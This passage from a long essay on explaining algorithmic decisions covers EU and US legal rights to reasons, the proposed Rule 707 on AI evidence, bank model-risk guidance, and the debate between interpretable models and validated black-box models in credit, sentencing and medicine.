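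The Court of Justice also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's rights case by case. Austria had a general rule denying people access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule. Loomis had no comparable procedure for getting a court to examine the COMPAS formula.

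The ruling covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the same court had decided, in a case about the German company SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if an official carefully weighs a score along with other evidence, the decision may fall outside the rule.

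The EU's AI Act is meant to cover some of those cases. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. People can claim it when a decision has serious effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, unless other EU law already gives the person this right.

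The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86, but they include the test for which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how much people can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

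American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't give failure to reach the required score as the only reason.

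The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Average of applicants who just passed | This applicant | Shortfall |
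|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The lender would report time in current job first, then existing debt. It must report the factors that actually affected its decision, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they affected it. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

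This is much less than CK's expert wanted. An applicant who reads "time in current job" can correct a mistaken employment record, but doesn't learn how long would have been enough. But the applicant gets the notice without suing, whereas CK was still in litigation more than five years after an Austrian court first agreed with her.

A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to work out how much each factor contributed to a low score. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The circular is only guidance, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires specific reasons.

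### Admitting evidence in court

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI program must show that the program meets this standard too.

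Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, does not clearly apply when nobody calls an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

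The opposing side can't cross-examine a program. A lawyer can ask a human expert about training, assumptions and past mistakes in front of the jury, but a program may contain errors that neither the lawyer nor the witness can find.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The original proposal, which Law360 quotes, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that a few commenters saw no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most thought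 the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and requires a party to give its opponent notice. The party would also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

A draft note to the rule deals directly with black boxes. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and that it has a low rate of error, for example through validation studies. The drafters thus begin by demanding an explanation and end by accepting a performance record, provided that someone qualified presents it. (They attribute the difficulty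 to machines that have learned to program themselves, which is misleading. A network whose parameters never change after training can be just as hard to explain.)

According to the draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A face recognition program that makes very few errors on passport photographs, for instance, might make many on blurred images from a camera in a dark car park. Judges should also ask whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side has had enough information about how and why it works.

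Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. In May, the committee decided not to seek comments on its revised draft until it had heard from technical experts. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the symposium that the committee scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a judge who faces a button-presser must use rules written for other purposes.

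### Answering for a bank's models

A large bank may use one model to approve loans, another to estimate its losses and another to look for money laundering. If a model is badly wrong, the bank can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. Regulators therefore want the bank to have people who can find out what is wrong with a model and get it changed.

From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance on model risk management for banks was SR 11-7. Three federal regulators then replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

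The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, emphasises in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

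A central idea in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Among other things, they judge whether the model's design makes sense. They can examine the theory behind some models, but the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore assess an opaque model partly by comparing its results with those of a simpler one.

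The bank should also compare the model's outputs with what happened later. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default within a year, and 3.5% of them do. The bank can tell that the model is wrong without looking inside it. But whether to adjust the model's figures or rebuild the model depends on the cause of the error. The economy may have got worse for everybody, or a new website may have attracted customers unlike the ones in the training data. Some knowledge of what the model relies on would make it easier to tell which.

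Outcomes can also arrive too late. Borrowers may take years to default on a mortgage, and a bank usually can't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Until the results come in, the bank has to rely more on judging whether the model's design is sensible.

A bank that buys a model remains responsible for it. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators accept that a vendor might not share its code, data or methods. They still consider it good practice for the bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and to keep checking its results.

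The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which includes large language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Some of these systems are among the hardest for banks to explain. The regulators consider both kinds too new and fast-changing to include, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the OCC lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, along with unsettled validation methods. In April the regulators said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI.

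### Whether people are owed reasons

All of these rules require explanation as a means to something else, such as a safer prescription or a successful appeal. Some philosophers argue that people are owed reasons even if the system used to judge them is very accurate.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent their interests and values to the people who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution. This ability matters because employers, lenders and public agencies have a lot of power over people who often can't avoid dealing with them.

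Self-advocacy requires information before and after a decision. If people know in advance what a lender looks for, they can decide whether to pay off a debt before applying, or whether to apply at all. If they learn afterwards why the lender refused, they can point out a mistake, object that the rule is unfair or hold someone responsible. An institution that hides its rules and reasons takes these abilities away even if its decisions are usually right, so greater accuracy would not fully answer the objection to secrecy.

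On this view, people need to know what justifies a rule as well as how it produced their result. A readable formula might show CK that her address lowered her score, but not why a phone company should be allowed to count her address against her. Someone at the company would have to defend that choice.

An obvious objection is that people who apply for credit mainly want the right decision, and that accuracy and a good system of appeals may serve them better than reasons. For example, suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 50 out of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, while a readable one wrongly refuses 80. If reasons enable 20 of those 80 to get their refusals reversed, 60 people still lose out, compared with 50 under the opaque model without reasons. If the lender also has a person review every rejected application afresh, using the applicant's bank statements, and this corrects half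 of the remaining errors, the opaque model leaves 25 people wrongly refused and the readable one 30. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No Right to an Explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases people have no such right.

The objection assumes that the opaque model is more accurate, which people dispute. It also assumes that appeals work well without reasons. An applicant who doesn't know why the lender refused has to guess which documents to send, and a reviewer who sees a low score may defer to it. Appeals also come too late to help anyone plan. Reasons from a human reviewer are not always reliable either, since people can be wrong about what influenced them.

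A more basic problem is that an accurate model may use facts it shouldn't. A lender's model might predict defaults slightly better by using an applicant's sex or neighbourhood, and the lower error rate would make the model seem better. No one can object to this unless someone knows which facts the model uses.

The objection is strongest in medicine, where a patient would usually be unwise to accept a worse diagnosis in exchange for a clearer one. It is weaker in credit and criminal sentencing, because the institution and the person it is judging may disagree about what a good result is. Vredenburgh's argument seems right in those cases, although it doesn't follow that a lender should give up a large gain in accuracy to provide fuller reasons.

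### What a performance record could supply

Suppose independent testers had followed 50,000 people for two years and found that 40% of those Dun & Bradstreet's model rated as poor risks failed to pay their bills, compared with 2% of everyone else. Suppose also that the figures were about the same for men and women and in every region.

A phone company deciding whether to buy the scores would have most of the information it needs, as long as the testers repeated the study regularly. It could work out how much money it would save by using the model and how many good customers it would turn away. If the results suddenly got worse, the company would want to know more about the model to repair it.

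A court could also use a record like this. Under the revised draft of Rule 707, an expert could present the study to show that the model is reliable even though nobody can explain it. The other side could argue that the case at hand differs from those in the study.

A doctor who had an equally good record of a sepsis model's performance would know how seriously to take its alarms in general. But doctors often have information about a patient that the model lacks. If a patient's heart is racing because of a panic attack, the doctor needs to know whether the heart rate raised the score. The doctor can't learn that from an error rate, but might from a list of the inputs and a quick recalculation with a normal heart rate.

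The record would help CK least. She could work out from it that 60% of the people with a rating like hers would have paid their bills, which might help her argue that the phone company was being too cautious. It would not show whether she was one of them, or whether the company had confused her with someone else. To find such a mistake, she would have to see what information the company had used about her.

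## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand

CK could check her credit rating for mistakes most easily if the model were simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. On the strictest view of what trust requires, organisations should always use such models when their decisions could seriously harm someone. People who hold this view accept that testing is useful but think it misses some dangerous errors. They also think most organisations would lose little or no accuracy by giving up opaque models.

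### Swartout's demand for justification

An early version of this view came from work on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes work on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses slightly above the helpful ones. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try an earlier version of the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and others asked why its advice made sense. When one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

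A program can answer the first kind of question by translating its own steps into English. It can't answer the second kind this way, because the programmers knew the medical reasons but never put them into the code. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. The XPLAIN system addressed this by writing the digitalis program itself from stored medical facts and general principles, and recording how it used them.

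Swartout thought doctors needed such reasons because they expect them from human consultants. A doctor asks whether the consultant considered a particular factor, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Rules of thumb that usually work can also fail in unusual cases, and an explanation can help a doctor notice when a case is beyond what the program can handle.

Swartout was too pessimistic in predicting that most doctors would reject a program that only collected data and gave an answer. Doctors at Duke took calls about a sepsis score that came with no reasons. But the distinction between following a program's steps and justifying them matters for models that learn from data. Nobody gives these models medical principles, so a doctor who can follow every step still has to judge whether the steps make sense.

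### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, wrote the best-known modern defence of the strict view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

Rudin's first reason is that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A simpler explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation.

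An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. A second program, built to explain the first, might reproduce its predictions fairly well by using race. People might then wrongly conclude that the model rated a defendant as high risk for being black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS.

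This part of the argument proves less than Rudin claims. A short explanation can be true even though it has to leave something out. If CK learns that she would have passed after two more years at her address, that can be exactly true of the model, even though she learns nothing about the rest of the formula. Rudin replies that such statements are generally not enough for serious decisions, partly because they don't help anyone combine a score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission. They could see it immediately if they had the formula.

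Rudin's second reason is that complicated models make mistakes harder to notice. Someone has to type in more than 130 pieces of information for the COMPAS questionnaire. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%. But equivant says the risk score doesn't use most of those entries, which would make the chance of an error affecting it lower. With ten relevant entries, it would be about 10%. That is still a lot of defendants, and one of them could stay in prison because of an unnoticed typing error. With a short formula, a defendant's lawyer could check the few entries that matter and redo the sum.

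The third reason is that an interpretable model is often just as accurate as a black-box one. Rudin's explanation is that data are limited, so many quite different formulas usually fit them about equally well. Rudin calls the collection of nearly best formulas the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one formula that people can understand. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and it could fail for any particular one.

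Companies have little incentive to look for a readable formula, because they can license a secret model for years but can't charge much for a few rules that anyone could copy. Rudin therefore suggests a law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one existed. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. It is hard to see a good objection to this, since it would take the seller some work but let a hospital or court see how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque model.

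### How interpretable models work

One of the simplest interpretable models is a short list of rules. A program called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
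3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that makes the following sum as small as possible:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but the program can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

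The resulting rule is plainly objectionable because it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence. A defendant could challenge that rule in court, whereas Loomis could not even establish how COMPAS used gender.

A points score such as CURB-65 adds up a few whole numbers. Doctors have designed hundreds of these scores, and software can now choose the points from data. But a simple score can be crude. CURB-65 gives a 64-year-old no points for age, and gives a 65-year-old and a 95-year-old one point each.

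Developers can make a score less crude by using several thresholds for each input. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, did this for people applying to borrow against their homes. In their model, more points mean more risk. One input is a credit rating, where a higher number means less risk. Every applicant who has a rating starts with −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 points if the rating is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant with a rating of 33 gets all of these, for a total of 1.799. An applicant with a rating of 73 gets only the first two, for a total of 0.269. The developers allowed only zero or positive points at each threshold, so a better rating can never make someone look riskier.

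A generalized additive model takes this further by giving each input its own curve. The model reads a value off each curve and adds the values up:

score = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

Here x<sub>1</sub> might be a patient's age and f<sub>1</sub> the curve for age. The baseline β<sub>0</sub> is the same for everyone. Training determines the shapes of the curves. The S-shaped function that neural networks use then turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>). If the curves are all straight lines, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

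*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The baseline score is about −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else is average and contributes nothing, the score is −2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e<sup>0.85</sup>), or 30%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age contributes about −0.27, which makes the risk 19%.

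A doctor can print one graph for each input and see what every value would add to the score. This is impossible with the neural network described earlier, because the effect of blood pressure depended on 999 other inputs.

Some inputs matter in combination, and developers can add terms for pairs of them. In the pneumonia data, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, and a coloured map of age against cancer shows this. Combinations of three or more inputs are harder to draw, so developers usually leave them out.

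### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

Caruana and colleagues also describe the history of the pneumonia model. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method they tried, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

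The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but it produced the alarming rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The rule was true of the data because hospitals had usually put asthma patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records predicts that asthma patients tend to survive, without accounting for the treatment that saves them. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it could deny asthma patients the care that had been keeping them alive.

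The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Nobody could read the networks to find out, so the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could fix this by changing one number.

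Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It too rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original researchers had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

They propose deleting a misleading term or redrawing its curve by hand. Suppose the asthma term is −0.30, an invented figure, and the feverish 86-year-old has asthma. The predicted risk is then 24%. Deleting the term raises it to 30%, and changing the term to +0.30 raises it to 37%.

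The graphs also revealed an oddity in the records. The risk curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked why, they found no recorded heart rates in that range, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

### London's reply and what the case proves

The philosopher Alex John London, who thinks tested accuracy matters more in medicine than explanations, replied that the low score for asthma patients is correct as a forecast of deaths under standard care. The records show how often patients died given the care they received. A hospital might use such forecasts to find patients who need more than standard care. The mistake is to read the score as a measure of how much a patient needs treatment, which depends on what would happen without treatment. London adds that this problem affects every patient in the records, since doctors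 treated all of them.

Caruana accepts part of this. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he says the original model is correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

London's reply also raises doubts about the repair. The records mostly describe asthma patients in intensive care, so they can't show how many would have died at home, and an expert who redraws the asthma curve is guessing. Doctors may also look at a clear graph and assume it shows causes. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that some would change if developers added or removed other inputs.

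The case is nevertheless a serious warning that testing can mislead. The asthma patients held out of the training data for testing had also gone to intensive care, so predicting that they would survive would have made a model look more accurate. Testing at a second hospital with the same admission policy would have given the same misleading result.

It is less clear that the case shows hospitals must use interpretable models. The researchers noticed the asthma rule in a readable model, but they didn't have to use that model with patients. Nobody observed the rule in the neural networks, either. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned it, while Caruana (2017) says only that they "probably" had. The researchers could have checked by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the outputs. Ashby's investigator used this method on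 the sealed box.

They could have done the same for each of the 46 inputs, but an input may affect patients differently, and 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. The additive model has 56 graphs, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon.

Another weakness of examining the data with a readable model and then using a different model on patients is that the second model may have learned patterns the first one missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the 1990s networks had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective. Nobody suspected this at the time, because the rule-learning program had not found those patterns. So the case is strong evidence that developers should fit a readable model to medical records before trusting any model trained on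 them, and somewhat weaker evidence that they should use the readable model on patients.

A readable model also wouldn't have helped without medical knowledge. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a model had made a similar mistake about an unfamiliar blood test, they might have taken it for a discovery.

### Accuracy on paper and benefit to patients

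London has called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", since patients may die if a hospital rejects the more accurate model. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal too, because a model helps patients only if doctors respond to it well.

In an invented example, an opaque model flags 90 of 100 patients who have a disease, but doctors distrust it and act on only 60% of those flags, so 54 patients get treatment. A readable model flags 85, and doctors act on 80% of those flags, so 68 patients get treatment even though the model is less accurate.

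Hatherley and colleagues support this with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake and people who find the program opaque. Even if doctors are wrong to prefer models they can understand, developers who want doctors to use their models have a reason to consider that preference.

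Some doctors may also have good reason for the preference, depending on how they use the program. Some of the pathologists Cai and colleagues interviewed just wanted it to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. A pathologist who works this way may care less about the program's accuracy than about why it picked out a particular area.

The argument is plausible, but Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate model because doctors could understand it. Clinicians also don't always resist opaque tools, as Henry and colleagues found with a sepsis tool. Patients may have different priorities from doctors. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. And if doctors act on more of a model's flags because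 they can understand it, they will also act on more of its false alarms.

Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque systems, and they think the risks may eventually fall enough to justify using them. They conclude that usually nobody can tell in advance which kind of model will be better for patients. They are right, so a hospital shouldn't choose between two models just by comparing their AUROCs.

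### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The claim that interpretable models are just as accurate is best supported for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or debt. Rudin's best-known example is the CORELS list, which had error rates similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks and can't show whether a more complex model would do better.

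A 2018 contest provided a more relevant test. FICO, which produces the main American credit score, released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity loans. It asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict which borrowers would fall badly behind on payments, and then to explain the model. Chen and colleagues entered an additive model instead. In their later comparison, the additive model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 73.1% for the best neural network. These differences are well within the margin of error.

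A team from IBM won first prize with an even simpler model, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021). The model had two rules with three conditions each, and was right 72% of the time. FICO had data scientists predict each model's output from the explanations they received, then scored the entries on the accuracy and speed of those predictions.

About half the borrowers in the contest data fell badly behind on their payments, so a coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. The best models were right only about 74% of the time. Many of the events that cause people to miss payments, such as a divorce or a lost job, probably don't appear in a credit file. When the inputs contain so little information about the outcome, a complex model can find few patterns that a simple one would miss.

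Larger comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, which are based on how often one method beats another. A method with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The table compares the TabArena result with three earlier ones.

| Comparison | Additive model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (AUROC) | 0.858 | 0.849 (LogitBoost) |
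| Hospital readmissions (AUROC) | 0.7833 | 0.7835 (LogitBoost) |
| FICO contest data (AUROC) | 0.806 | 0.800 (XGBoost) |
| TabArena (Elo) | 1,292 | 1,569 (RealMLP, a neural network) |

The additive model in TabArena is the explainable boosting machine, a newer version of Caruana's method. A gap of 277 Elo points means RealMLP should beat it on about 83% of datasets. Elo measures how often a method loses, but not by how much. Choosing the best method for each dataset would have reduced the additive model's error by an average of 14.4%, and RealMLP's by 6.4%. So using an opaque model does improve accuracy, though not by a huge amount.

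Opaque methods have improved since then. The newest are tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained on a very large number of tables and can then make predictions about a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) finds that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than methods that combine many decision trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model of that name is 450 Elo points ahead of CatBoost, one of the best tree methods, in one comparison and almost 700 ahead in another. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 methods on which TabPFN-3.5 wins 92% of its contests. CatBoost was already about 200 points ahead of the additive model in TabArena, so the gap between the best opaque and interpretable models has probably grown.

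Additive models lose accuracy mainly when the outcome depends on several inputs together. Suppose three drugs are safe in any pair but dangerous if a patient takes all three. A neural network can capture this, but a sum of single and paired terms can't fully do so. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are still competitive on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. Many hospitals and small lenders have small tabular datasets.

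Interpretable methods also differ in how well they predict and how long they take to train. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, did best at predicting quantities. Methods that most strongly favored small models took much longer to train.

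Rudin makes the good objection that all such contests use fixed datasets. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and others worked with repair notes and cable records, some dating from the 1890s. Switching algorithms on the same data changed performance by 1% at most. Reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again improved the predictions much more. A benchmark can't measure this advantage. But a team could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train an opaque one on the result, so the example mostly supports using interpretable models during development.

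Some researchers hope to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a pretrained neural network to draw the curves of an additive model. People can't follow how the network chose the curves, but they can read them and check every prediction made from them.

Some additive models are also interpretable only in a limited sense. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can usefully look at the six terms that contributed most to one patient's score, but hardly anyone will check all the graphs for another misleading rule like the one about asthma.

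### Images and language

Single pixels mean nothing on their own, so a points score would be useless for an X-ray. For images, Rudin proposes a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Given a picture of a bird, it might find that the head resembles a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head and the throat a typical sparrow's throat, then add up these similarities to identify the species. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, claims that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision tests.

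Calling this design "interpretable" stretches the word, because a deep network still computes how similar two patches are in a way people can't follow. A radiologist could see that the program matched a shadow on a lung to a shadow in an earlier case, but not whether it did so because of the shape or because both images came from the same machine. The comparisons are more informative than a label alone, since they actually produce the answer, but people can follow only that last step. Matching the image networks of 2018 also doesn't show that this design would match the stronger ones hospitals can buy now.

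Interpretable models work well for some language tasks but not others. A developer can sort customer complaints by topic with a readable model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. No interpretable model can draft a contract, answer a legal question or summarise a long medical record nearly as well as a large language model. Rudin's mandate applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would not restrict language models in that kind of work, even though they are among the most opaque systems that professionals use. It would have the most effect on credit and crime scores.

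An organisation can sometimes limit how much a decision relies on an opaque model. A hospital could have a language model search a patient's notes for the five facts used in CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score, and show where it found each one. A nurse could check those facts against the notes, and a doctor could still add up the points by hand.

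## The view that validated performance is enough

Many tasks have no equivalent of CURB-65, and the most accurate model available is one that nobody can follow. London, who replied to Caruana about the asthma patients, thinks a hospital in such cases should judge the model by how well it does in careful tests. People who hold this view think good test results can justify relying on a model without an explanation, though they don't object to explanations.

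### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Since the ancient Greeks, people have expected experts to be able to explain what they do. London, writing in 2019, accepts that structural engineers can do this. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a given load and tell the client which parts of the design are essential and which are negotiable. Swartout wanted doctors' computer programs to justify their advice in much the same way.

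London thinks this asks too much of medicine, because nobody understands the body as well as engineers understand bridges. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain and prescribed it for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, also knowing that it helped but still uncertain why.

A convincing theory can also harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to come back. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer, and more were dying, than in the comparison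 group.

Such failures are common. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there. Most of the failed drugs had a plausible theory behind them. London concludes that the result of a rigorous trial usually deserves more confidence than the theory meant to explain it.

The examples are strong evidence against accepting an explanation in place of a test, but Caruana and Rudin don't propose doing that. The examples are weaker evidence about how to choose between a readable model and an opaque one after testing both.

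London replies that reading a model may be less useful than it seems. One model for predicting which patients would return to hospital learned to associate a negative cocaine test with a higher risk. A doctor who discovers this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient well.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. An old trial of aspirin is still good evidence, but a trial of last year's version of a program may be weak evidence about this year's. People also decide how an algorithm works, so they can choose to build a different one.

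### What a more accurate test is worth

London cares so much about accuracy mainly because errors hurt patients. Suppose 500 of the people a hospital tests for a disease have it. An opaque model with a sensitivity of 95% would miss 25 of them, and a readable model with a sensitivity of 90% would miss 50. In London's view, anyone who recommends the readable model should be able to point to a benefit that makes up for the 25 additional missed cases.

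Sensitivity doesn't settle the matter, however, because it ignores the 9,500 people who are well. Suppose the opaque model has a specificity of 80% and the readable one 90%:

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 475 | 450 |
| Sick people missed | 25 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 950 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 20% | 32% |

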